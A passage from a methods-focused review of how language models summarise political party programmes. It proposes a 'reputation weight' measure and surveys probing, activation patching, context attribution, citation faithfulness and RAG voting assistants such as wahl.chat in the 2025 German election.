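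Vague pledges cause a different problem because they are too easy to match. *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction* (2019) graded sentences from 22 Australian programmes by specificity. "Labor will build a stronger and more productive economy" counts as a general pledge because it names an intangible goal and no way of reaching it. Almost any claim about the economy could match that sentence, so researchers should report results for specific pledges separately.

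Suppose a programme contains 400 pledges, 40 of them on migration, and a model's summary of it makes 50 claims, 11 of them on migration. Of the 50 claims, 46 match something in the programme. Some of these combine several pledges, so the 46 claims report 60 pledges in total, 13 of them on migration.

- **Precision** is the proportion of claims that match a pledge: 46/50, or 92%.
- **Coverage** is the proportion of pledges that the summary reports: 60/400, or 15%.
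- **The share of space** for migration is 40/400, or 10%, in the programme and 11/50, or 22%, in the summary.

Low coverage is normal in a summary, but it should be about equally low for every issue. The summary included 13 of the 40 migration pledges (33%) and 47 of the 360 other pledges (13%), making a migration pledge 2.5 times as likely to appear. Correcting the four unmatched claims would raise precision to 100% but would not necessarily change this imbalance.

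Researchers have to sort the programme and its summary into issues by the same rules, because category names can be misleading. Attia and Chudziak found that the Manifesto Project's "Economic Goals" category holds only economic statements that fit nowhere more specific. A party with a detailed economic plan therefore scores low in that category, but the models rated economic goals as a top priority with high confidence.

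### Reputation weight

The doubling of migration's share from 10% to 22% doesn't show where the extra emphasis came from. To compare the shift with the party's reputation, the researcher asks the same model for a closed-book summary of the same length, giving it only the party's name. Reputation weight measures how far the open-book summary has moved from the programme towards this closed-book picture:

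reputation weight = (*s* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

The reputation weight for an issue is (*s* − *p*)/(*r* − *p*), where *s*, *p* and *r* are the issue's shares of the summary, the programme and the closed-book summary. If migration takes up 22% of the summary, 10% of the programme and 40% of the closed-book summary, the weight is (22 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.4. The emphasis has moved 40% of the way from the programme to the model's picture of the party. A negative value means the emphasis moved away from that picture, and a value above 1 means the emphasis moved beyond it.

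The ratio is unstable when *r* is close to *p*. With a programme share of 10% and a closed-book share of 12%, a summary share of 11% gives a weight of 0.5, 13% gives 1.5 and 9% gives −0.5. One or two claims can cause differences of that size in the summary share. If *r* equals *p*, the ratio is undefined, because the programme and the reputation imply the same summary share.

Combining the issues avoids most of this trouble. The formula below finds the single weight *w* that best fits all the shifts, and it gives more influence to issues on which the programme and the closed-book summary differ widely:

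*w* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *pᵢ*)(*rᵢ* − *pᵢ*) / Σ(*rᵢ* − *pᵢ*)²

The table applies it to invented shares.

| Issue | Programme | Closed-book summary | Open-book summary | Reputation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 10% | 40% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Economy | 30% | 20% | 28% | 0.20 |
| Infrastructure | 35% | 20% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Welfare | 25% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| All issues combined | | | | 0.38 |

Welfare hardly affects the combined figure because its programme and closed-book shares are only 5 points apart. Taken alone, the welfare result suggests that the model ignored the programme.

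Single summaries are also too short to give a reliable result. In a ten-sentence summary, one more sentence on migration raises migration's share by 10 percentage points and its weight by 0.33. Even if the model drew 50 claims at random, the weight would typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction. Researchers therefore need to average over many summaries.

Studies of whole-programme summaries also need a reliable way to extract claims from prose. Attia and Chudziak tested two extraction methods using prompts that already contained the right answers. They recovered the right answer 95.6% of the time when each reply ended with a line in a fixed format, but only 72.3% of the time when a program searched the free text for it.

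There is reason to expect large gaps between *r* and *p*. In *Wahlprogramm-Check 2025*, an analysis of German programmes, Brettschneider and Thoms point out that a party's typical themes are those it covers more intensively than other parties do, and that it also covers much else. Models are more accurate about how parties compare on an issue than about how much of a programme the issue takes up, so a closed-book summary may present what distinguishes a party from others as the main subject of its programme.

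The gaps should be widest for small parties with a signature issue. Gessler and Hutter (2026), in *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data*, compared coded programmes with newspaper coverage of 111 election campaigns in 15 European countries. The two sources mostly agreed on parties' positions but differed significantly on how much parties emphasised each issue, especially for niche parties and for less prominent issues outside economics. If models learn reputations partly from news coverage, a reputation effect should be easiest to find in these cases.

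### Recovering emphasis from a programme

Researchers need to know how well models can judge emphasis before they blame a party's reputation for a skewed summary. Benoit and Laver (2026) tested this in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* with 246 programmes from 21 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each complete programme and asked how important six issues were in it: economic policy, social policy, immigration, the EU, the environment and decentralisation. They told the model to judge strictly from the text and not to use outside knowledge.

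They asked in four ways and compared the answers with expert surveys.

| Task for the model | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Score each issue from 0 to 10 | 0.43 |
| Divide a total of 1 among the six issues | 0.48 |
| Rank the issues | 0.45 |
| Choose the more important issue in each pair | 0.27 |

Dividing a fixed total worked best, and it is also the task most like writing a summary, because giving more space to one issue leaves less for the others. Without the fixed total, the model gave both economic and social policy an average of about 9.5 out of 10. Pairwise choices worked worst, perhaps because a small difference between two issues counted as much as a large one. The models that Attia and Chudziak tested compared parties well on a single issue, but this result suggests that comparing issues within one party is harder.

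Experts had scored each issue without a fixed total. When Benoit and Laver rescaled the experts' scores in the same way as the model's, the average correlation rose to 0.63, though only 72 programmes had the necessary scores. It was highest for the environment (0.81) and immigration (0.77) and lowest for social policy (0.24). In the earlier study by Benoit and colleagues, the correlations between models and experts on parties' positions were 0.87 to 0.92 for the models' four best issues.

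A model may read a programme correctly and still match the experts less closely, because the experts were judging parties in general. Benoit and Laver also argue that parties hide their priorities more than their positions. Few parties want to tell some of their supporters that the issue those supporters care about most comes second.

The model's average emphasis was closer to that of the coded programmes than to the experts' judgments. It gave economic and social policy 65% of the total and immigration 6%. Experts gave those two issues considerably less and most of the others more. A model that relied on parties' reputations should have resembled the experts, so this is good evidence that the text shaped its answers.

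The averages could still hide a shift in particular parties, and the results for individual programmes are harder to interpret. Across 63 programmes, the model's division of emphasis correlated with the coded shares at 0.56 on average, ranging from 0.87 for the environment to −0.07 for social policy. Much of the failure on social policy probably comes from mismatched definitions, since the prompt put welfare and education under social policy but the coded measure counts them as economic. Benoit and Laver also conclude that the model did about as well as human coders when judged against experts. This conclusion is hard to check because the correlations they print for the human coders are identical to the model's on all six issues, which looks like a copying error.

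To test whether outside knowledge influenced the scores, Benoit and Laver added a seventh issue, defence against asteroids. Gemini described the issue as important when they asked about it in a chat, but gave it a score of zero for every programme. This shows that the model did not add an important issue that was missing from the text, but it is little evidence about the effect of party reputations, because no party is known for its asteroid policy. A harder test would be to delete every passage on immigration from a radical-right programme. If the model still scored immigration above zero, the party's reputation would be the likely reason.

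The model's immigration scores also agreed with the experts' more closely for far-right parties than for others. Benoit and Laver suggest that this is because far-right programmes emphasise the issue unmistakably. The model's existing knowledge of which far-right parties care most about immigration could also explain the closer agreement.

Programme length made no clear difference to agreement with experts. When Benoit and Laver sorted the programmes into four groups from shortest to longest, the average correlations with experts were 0.59, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.54. This suggests that accuracy doesn't fall as programmes get longer, but it doesn't show that the model reports what long programmes say, because a model that relied on the party's reputation instead would still agree with the experts.

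The study has no closed-book scores, so nobody can calculate a reputation weight from it. Benoit and Laver mention that models give plausible answers about parties' priorities without a document, but they advise against using such answers as data because nobody can trace them to a source. A test of reputation, however, needs these answers because they supply *r*.

An older result suggests why the closed-book comparison matters. Le Mens and Gallego found that models tracked differences between programmes of the same British party less well when given whole programmes in one prompt than when reading sentence by sentence. Careless reading could explain this, but so could relying on a fixed picture of each party instead of details from a particular year.

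### Parliamentary debates as a proxy

Unlike Benoit and Laver, who measured scores, Cunningham and colleagues measured what models include when they summarise a long political text. They used 50 debates from the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3) produced a total of 2,000 summaries.

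For each speaker, another model, Qwen3, extracted everything the summary attributed to that person. Cunningham and colleagues then compared the extracted text with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Speakers missing from the summary scored near 0. Human checkers judged 96% of a sample of the extractions accurate.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and often omitted the middle of the debate. GPT-5 showed only a weak effect. The table gives the average scores implied by the published regression.

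| Model and method | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In the staged method, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the entries under each heading across speeches before writing the final summary. This improved results for speakers in the middle but somewhat worsened them for the first. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order.

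Summaries scored lower for speakers of languages with less material online, most clearly when Claude wrote them. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some of the content, and the similarity score is less reliable for smaller languages.

The Claude models also represented left-of-centre groups more accurately than other groups. Phi-4 did too, but this was visible only with the staged method, because its ordinary summaries left out too many speakers from every group. The advantage came mainly from the summaries including more of what left-of-centre speakers said. The summaries did not clearly contain more invented claims about the other groups, so a check for false statements would have missed most of the advantage.

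Reputation may not explain the party difference. Left-of-centre speakers may have made points that were easier to summarise, or the models may favour left-of-centre content whoever says it. Cunningham and colleagues did not swap the speakers' party labels, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Debates are also only a proxy for programmes. A summary of one of these debates has to divide its space among an average of about 25 speeches by various speakers and make clear who said what. A programme has one author, so its summary divides the space among issues instead. The effect of speaking order suggests that a chapter's position could matter in a programme, but gives no estimate of how much.

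The closest study of programme summaries is by Benoit and colleagues. Each of their summaries covered a single issue, so the prompt fixed the space for each issue in advance. That design suits measuring positions, but it prevents the summaries from shifting emphasis between issues, which is the concern here. No published study appears to have compared the balance of issues in summaries of whole programmes with both the text and a closed-book summary.

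### Other causes of skewed emphasis

A reputation weight of 0.4 describes the direction of a shift, but reputation is only one possible cause of that shift. Anything that increases the share given to a party's best-known issue will produce a positive weight.

A summary may overemphasise a party's signature issue because the programme puts it in the first chapter, which some models weight most heavily. To remove this effect, the researcher shuffles the chapters and averages the summaries over many orders, so that each issue appears equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Summarising each chapter separately also helps, provided that combining the summaries doesn't give every chapter equal space regardless of its length.

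Parties may write most vividly about the issues they are known for, and models might select those passages for their style. Some evidence suggests that models prefer pronounced views. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarise together. Centrist views made up 4% to 22% of the summaries, compared with the third that an even selection would have given them. That study used news articles, so it is only indirect evidence about programmes.

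The control is to rewrite the whole programme in a uniform, plain style before the model summarises it. The rewriter should not know the party's name, since knowing it could introduce a stereotype. If migration takes up a smaller share of the summary after the rewrite, wording explains part of the original shift.

Some of that shift may have been justified, however. Benoit and Laver note that one strongly worded sentence can show more commitment than a dozen mild ones, so a careful human reader might also give migration a larger share of the summary than its 10% share of the pledges. Summaries by people who read the programme without the party's name would show how much more space such readers give it.

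Models may make every party's language more neutral. This mainly changes the tone of a summary, but it can also change the emphasis if a model drops heated passages instead of rewording them. A summary of a radical-right party's programme would then give less space to migration, and the estimated reputation weight would be too low.

A model's general tendency to write neutrally can easily look like a reaction to a party. In the browser study, an average of 41.2% of articles favourable to the Republicans got summaries with a more neutral stance, compared with 22.6% of articles hostile to them. But the two groups contained different articles, and Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles' writers may have expressed approval and hostility in different ways. Researchers can control for this by giving the model the same programme under several party names, real and invented. The general tendency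 affects every version, so only the differences between versions can come from the name.

The wording of the prompt can affect what a summary covers. "What does the AfD stand for?" is a question about the party, while "Summarise this document" directs the model to the text. A request for the points voters care about most could justify extra space for migration. TU Dortmund University's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* reports that tools built to answer from German party programmes sometimes deviated significantly from those programmes, and that their answers depended heavily on the user's input. Researchers should therefore use several neutral wordings, fix the summary length, and use the same prompts for every party name and for the closed-book summary.

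Changing only the party's name keeps the chapter order, wording and prompt the same. Suppose migration takes up 10% of the AfD's programme, 40% of the closed-book summary, 22% of the summary under the AfD's name and 16% under invented names. The reputation weight is then 0.4 with the AfD's name and 0.2 with invented names, so the AfD's name accounts for half of the shift. The other half could come from any of the four causes above, or from the model recognising the AfD's programme without its name.

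## Evidence from inside the model

If a summary of the AfD's programme overemphasises migration even under an invented party name, the summary alone does not show whether the model recognised the programme. Researchers can search the model's activations for signs that it has identified the party. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each word as it reads and writes. It computes them in a series of layers, each revising the output of the one before. Researchers can also alter the activations to test whether identifying the party changes the summary.

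Most of this work needs open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. Outsiders can study Llama, Qwen or Gemma this way, but not the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Context attribution, which measures how the text supplied to a model affects its answer, needs only the probability the model assigns to a given sentence, but commercial services rarely provide this for text the user supplies. A cruder version works with any chatbot. The researcher deletes a passage, asks for the summary again several times, and counts how often a claim reappears.

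### Reading the party from the activations

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a label from activations. To build one, a researcher runs texts by known parties through the language model and records the activations *h* at one layer. A regression then finds the weights *ω* for which the score *s* = *h* · *ω* best separates the parties. The researcher tests the probe on texts left out of the regression.

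A probe can predict a politician's ideology from the activations that the politician's name produces in a language model. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) tested three small open models with 552 prompts, each containing little besides the name of a US politician. The best probes' rankings of politicians from liberal to conservative correlated with voting records at about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the records were randomly shuffled. The same probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned something more general than individual voting scores.

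These results are the internal counterpart of closed-book answers. They are weak evidence of whether a summary of a named party's programme is faithful, because even a perfectly faithful model would have the party's name in its activations after reading the cover page. A probe is more useful on a masked programme, where it can test whether the model has re-identified the party.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to compare what a model reports with what a probe can find. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4% of the time when asked for the author's party. A probe on layer 18 of the same model reached an AUC of 0.935, meaning it would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. Ordering a pair is easier than classifying one tweet, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. If the scores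 follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Tam reports, the best cut-off would classify about 84% of tweets correctly.

Asking a model to name the author of a masked text may therefore understate how much it has recognised. But part of the gap arises because the probe learned from thousands of labelled tweets which patterns go with which party, and the model itself may never make that connection.

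### What alignment training changed

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used the layer 18 direction to study alignment training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behavioural norms. The study compared the Instruct model with the base model, which has not had this training, on 84 sentence openings such as "Medicare for All would". The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base model often wrote as an advocate, while the Instruct model described several points of view.

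Tam then split the activations into thousands of features and identified five with recognisable partisan themes, such as attacks on the Biden administration. Some were active in the base model, but all five were inactive in the Instruct model on every prompt. When Tam artificially added two of them while the models generated text, the base model produced partisan text and the Instruct model stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

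"Severed" is too strong, because *The Amplifying Mirror* had already restored the connection. Pushing the same Instruct model one way along the whole partisan direction made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise, and pushing it the other way produced "be a nightmare for taxpayers". In *The Neutral Mask*, adding a single partisan feature moved the score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction. The two papers may also have prompted the model differently, since it continued the sentence in *The Amplifying Mirror* but wrote a chat-style reply in *The Neutral Mask*. If a chat format ended every prompt with the same words, those words alone could have made the scores more alike.

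The narrower range of scores also needs careful interpretation, because Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model and warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right. The base model's highest score comes from a single prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation. Without that prompt, the standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so it explains only a little of the narrowing.

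A probe can also measure something other than its label. The Instruct model's scores were nearly all on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam found that most of this offset was a constant that came from the tweet collection. The largest remaining part came from a feature for numbered points and formal language, which Republicans used more in their tweets. A probe trained on party programmes could likewise learn the layout of each party's programme instead of the party's politics.

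European parties add another difficulty because they differ on more than one dimension. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up separate concepts. A left–right probe might treat the AfD and the Rassemblement National as similar despite their different economic policies.

Tam's experiments show that partisan information can remain inside a model whose writing sounds neutral, so a neutral tone is weak evidence that a party's reputation had no influence on which issues a summary includes. But neither experiment gave the model a document to summarise, so they do not show that reputation had such an influence. Zhang notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

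### Texts that models find hard to predict

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict parties' texts. A model reading a text gives each next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For a text *t* of *L* tokens, perplexity is

PPL(*t*) = 2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ P(*t*)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For party programmes, Lerner and Yvon used a related measure, bits of surprise per character. Longer texts scored better, so Lerner and Yvon sampled the texts to give every party in a language a similar distribution of lengths.

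Researchers tested ten models on party programmes published since 2018, split into sentences. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how predictable their sentences were, giving 4 points to the most predictable family and 0 to the least. A model that treated the families equally would give each an average of 2 points.

| Party family | Average points, lowest to highest across the ten models |
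|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. In Portuguese, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed about 20% more bits for a text from the radical-right party Chega than for one from the Socialist Party (an average of 141 versus 117).

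Party families are not equally represented in every language, so Lerner and Yvon also used European Parliament proceedings in which every sentence exists in 21 languages. Speeches from the large centre-left and centre-right groups were again easy to predict, and those from members without a group were the hardest. But speeches from Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, were almost as easy to predict as those of the two large groups, while the Greens' were much harder. The differences therefore can't be explained simply by right-wing texts being harder to predict. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the models gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the differences arise in the first stage of training.

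Text that is hard to predict, such as an unusual proposal, may still be easy to summarise accurately. Lerner and Yvon found that groups with less predictable speeches tended to get worse translations, but they compared only eight groups and did not test summaries. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, hiding the AfD's name reduced the softening of its language. The difficulty of the text cannot explain this reduction, because the rest of the passage stayed the same.

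The same measure could test for reputation more directly if a researcher calculated the probability of each sentence with and without the party's name:

log₂ P(*t* | party name) − log₂ P(*t*)

If the AfD's name made sentences on migration easier to predict and sentences on railways harder, the model would have treated migration as a likely topic for the party to write about. Its summary might still follow the programme, because a model's summaries can differ from its predictions.

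### Removing sentences from the programme

Context attribution traces a claim in a summary to the parts of the text that led the model to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the document into sentences and choose one claim from the summary.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences and calculate how probable the same claim is given what remains. Repeat this with other selections.
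3. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a linear model that predicts them from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight in that linear model as its attribution score.

Suppose a claim about asylum has a probability of 60% when one sentence is present and 10% when it is missing. The log-odds fall from 0.41 to −2.20, so the sentence gets a score of about 2.6. If a claim about the debt brake stays at 60% whichever sentences are missing, its source is probably the model's memory or the party's name. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the scores for a text of 98 sentences. They also tested the method on summaries of news articles, where only a few sentences mattered for a typical claim.

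Party programmes repeat points more often than news articles do. If three sentences each contain the asylum promise and any one of them is enough for the model's answer, deleting only one doesn't change that answer. Deleting a random half of the text removes all three only one time in eight, and each sentence gets a score of about 0.65 instead of the 2.6 it would get if it were the only one. A researcher could delete all passages on an issue together, but would then learn less about which passage the model used.

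The method is also weakest when programme and reputation agree. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*) trained models on one set of cybersecurity texts and then gave them questions with a mixture of those texts and new ones. They adapted four attribution methods to tell the training texts from the new ones, and the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test is somewhat harsh, because a model can still read a passage whose content it learned in training. But it shows that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could have answered without it.

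Summaries raise another problem, since each sentence depends on the ones before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that standard methods count only the prompt's direct influence and miss its influence through text the model has already written. If the AfD's name leads a model to open with migration, and that opening leads to four more sentences on migration, these methods may not attribute those four sentences to the name.

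### Copying the party label between runs

Activation patching changes the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. A researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first.

Take the ambiguous Austrian sentence "Immigration will be clearly regulated". Give it to an open model under the heading "FPÖ programme" and again under "Greens programme", then ask what the party wants. The outcome to measure is the log-odds of the answer "restrict immigration" against "make immigration easier". Suppose this is 2 with the FPÖ label and −1 with the Green label. The researcher now copies the activations at the word "FPÖ" into the Green run, in the same position and layer, and calculates

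recovery = (patched − Greens) / (FPÖ − Greens).

If the patched run gives 0.5, recovery is (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 50%. The copied activations moved the answer halfway to the FPÖ result.

Copying the label's activations before the first layer is the same as changing the label, so recovery there must be 100% and gives no more information than an ordinary label swap. Repeating the copy at later layers and at other words does give new information. For example, copying only the activations at the words of the sentence tests whether the label changed how the model processed those words.

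| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both labels give the same answer without patching | The label has no effect on this sentence, and there is nothing to trace. |
| Copying the activations at the sentence's words moves the answer | The party's name changed how the model read the sentence. |
| Copying them has no effect, but copying the label's activations does | The name affected the answer by a route that bypasses the reading of the sentence. |
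| An invented party's label moves the answer as much as the FPÖ's | The effect does not come from the FPÖ's reputation. |

As with an ordinary label swap, the effect is evidence of a stereotype only if it remains strong on an explicit sentence, such as "We will admit more immigrants". Another check is to put the label after the sentence. These models process text from left to right, so the label then cannot affect the activations at the sentence's words, and any remaining effect must arise later in the text.

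The two runs must be closely matched. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studied models trained on contradictory biographies, warns that copying activations from a prompt about a different person adds noise from other differences between the two people. Its experiments instead copied activations between two versions of a model, one of which had seen no contradictions. In a political version, researchers could train two copies of a model on articles about the same fictional party, portrayed as hostile to immigration in one set and favourable to it in the other. The two runs would then use the same prompt and differ only in the party's reputation.

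Earlier work suggests where in a model trained knowledge might displace a text. Jeripity Venkata describes two ways this can happen: attention heads, which carry information between words, fail to retain the text, or feed-forward modules overwrite it with what the model learned in training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found evidence that a single direction in the activations may help determine whether a model follows its context or its prior knowledge.

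Even if patching does not change the output, the label may still affect it, because the model may carry the same information in several places. When Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama's activations, some answers still leaned to one side. Whole programmes are harder to test because they name the party many times and reveal it in other ways, and a result for one sentence would not show whether the label changes what a summary emphasises. No published study appears to have used activation patching to test whether summaries of party programmes follow the party's label.

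### Citations and stated reasoning

Most users cannot inspect a model's activations, but they can read its citations and, with some chatbots, an account of its reasoning. A citation can be correct without being faithful, meaning that the cited document supports the answer but was not its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document containing the same fact.

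In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often answers with citations come from memory. Like Longpre and colleagues, they replaced facts in the supporting passages with false ones. Most of the changed facts were dates. Six open models still gave the original fact in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases where the answer's source could be determined. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the remembered answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

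The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, they rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish remembered answers from the others. A careful reader could have spotted these errors because the cited passage gave a different date. With an unaltered document, the remembered answer would usually match the passage, so the citation would look correct.

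Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether similar wording can attract a citation. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. Although the original source was available, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 3% on questions based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded correct answers made no clear improvement. The added words sometimes state part of the answer, so a moved citation can be reasonable, but it is poor evidence of where the answer came from. Both studies used small models, so the rates may differ in the leading chatbots.

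Even faithful citations would not explain a summary's emphasis, because each one covers only a single claim.

There is less direct evidence on stated reasoning, and none of it concerns party programmes. Khan and Bhuyan describe a 2025 study of two AI search agents whose written reasoning did not always match their searches, the information they found or their answers. However, the largest Qwen model that Abbas and colleagues tested did reveal a conflict in about a quarter of its records, where it reported the false date, gave the real one and objected to the source. The smaller models almost never did this.

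An answer that separates the programme from what the party is known for is useful, but one that mentions only the programme may still draw on what the model learned in training. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) proposes letting models cite their own trained knowledge as a source. Such citations would help readers if they were reliable, but the model would generate them in the same way as any others. A reader can test either kind of citation by deleting every passage in the programme that makes the promise and asking again. If the model repeats the claim, it did not need those passages, though it may still have used them the first time.

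## Chatbots that search the web and voting tools

A public chatbot usually has to find its own sources. It may search the web, keep a few passages out of thousands, and place a paragraph from the AfD's programme beside a newspaper profile, an encyclopaedia entry and a rival party's description. The model can then repeat a stereotype about the party by accurately reporting a retrieved page, regardless of what it learned in training.

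Retrieved text can also be forged. Before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, pro-government media circulated a fake, AI-written programme for Tisza, the main opposition party, with promises such as extra taxes on pets. The European Digital Media Observatory's analysis *Hungary's 2026 election* reports that a tabloid about these promises went to every household despite a court ruling. A chatbot that found such a page while answering a question about Tisza's tax plans could have summarised the page accurately and still misreported the party's programme.

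### Tracing one question

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. A user might ask one whether the AfD agrees with a statement from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat that the federal police should be allowed to use automated facial recognition at railway stations. The party's reputation can affect the query, the ranking of texts, the selection of passages and the writing of the answer.

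The software first turns the question into a search query, often using a language model. If the model adds "migration" or "borders" because the question mentions the AfD, the search will favour pages on those subjects. The user's wording can have the same effect. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a test in which researchers asked four chatbots questions built on the campaign messages of Tisza and the governing party, Fidesz. With Fidesz's messages, Gemini reinforced the error in the question in half the cases and Grok repeated false or misleading elements in five of eight responses, while ChatGPT and Copilot made no such mistakes. With Tisza's messages, Copilot did worst, with errors in five responses.

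Next, the software ranks passages by how closely they match the query. A common method converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, but it doesn't show who wrote the passage. An article headed "What the AfD wants on surveillance" may well score higher than the relevant paragraph of the programme, because programmes mostly use "we" instead of the party's name. Web search engines also tend to rank popular pages higher, and these are more likely to contain the familiar description of a party.

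Only the highest-ranked passages reach the model. The German tool wahl.chat gave two incompatible answers to the facial recognition question, depending on how researchers worded it. One answer was that the AfD rejects the software because it wants as little surveillance as possible. The other was that the AfD wants the federal police to have the latest search technology, which could include facial recognition. Both points may come from the AfD's programme. If the two passages score 0.71 and 0.70, a small change in wording can reverse their order, and a system that keeps only the top passage will report half of the party's position.

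Finally, the model writes the answer. "Could include" is an inference, since the passage evidently didn't mention facial recognition. The model can fill such gaps from parametric knowledge, as it often did in the controlled tests when passages were missing or vague. Restricting the search to party programmes keeps text from newspapers and opponents out of the context, but it doesn't prevent the model from filling gaps this way.

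### The 2025 German study of voting tools

Wahl.chat began in November 2024 as a student project. *Wahl.chat*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, describes it as an assistant that uses parties' election programmes to answer questions. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared it and a similar tool, WAHLWEISE, with the Wahl-O-Mat a few weeks before the February 2025 election. Wahl.chat combined an OpenAI model with passages from programmes and other sources, and used the search service Perplexity to add current information from the web. WAHLWEISE combined Meta's Llama with passages from programmes.

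They asked each tool about all 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for five parties: the SPD, Greens, FDP (a liberal party), CDU and AfD. Each question had two versions, one offering the options agree, disagree and neutral and the other asking only whether the party agreed, for a total of 380 questions per tool.

| Tool | Answers that differed from the party's official one | Range across the five parties |
|---|---|---|
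| wahl.chat | 25% | 21% (AfD) to 32% (Greens) |
| WAHLWEISE | 54% | 50% to 62% |

These rates don't measure how often the tools misreported the programmes. Wahl.chat gave the opposite of the official stance in only 5.5% of its answers, or 21 of 380. In the other mismatches, either the tool or the party was neutral. Some of these answers may be faithful to the programmes, because the Wahl-O-Mat includes positions on subjects that a party's programme doesn't cover. Martin Schiele, one of WAHLWEISE's makers, had already told heise online's *Electorally* that his team tried the Wahl-O-Mat questions and did not always find an answer in the programmes. Dormuth and colleagues also counted WAHLWEISE's refusals as neutral, including those on the abortion statement, which the tool's filter blocked for every party.

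Missing text does not explain all the errors. When asked one version of the question about military support for Ukraine, WAHLWEISE said the SPD did not agree, and when asked the other, it said the party was neutral. The SPD's programme explicitly supports military aid, so the tool either failed to retrieve the passage or failed to use it.

The wording of the question had a large effect on WAHLWEISE's answers. In 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it reported agreement or neutrality when the question offered a neutral option, but disagreement when the question did not. No combination changed the other way. A party's reputation does not depend on whether a question offers a neutral option, so much of WAHLWEISE's error rate probably reflects a tendency to answer "no" when it had little evidence.

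Some of the published errors contradict the party's reputation. The FDP told the Wahl-O-Mat that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.chat inferred from passages about climate-friendly technology and carbon trading that the party might oppose this. A model that relied on the FDP's reputation as an opponent of state bans would more likely have given the right answer. Relying on reputation would also more likely have given the right answer for the SPD, which led the government that was sending weapons to Ukraine. These examples look more like retrieval failures or poor inferences than stereotypes, but they are too few to show how common each cause was.

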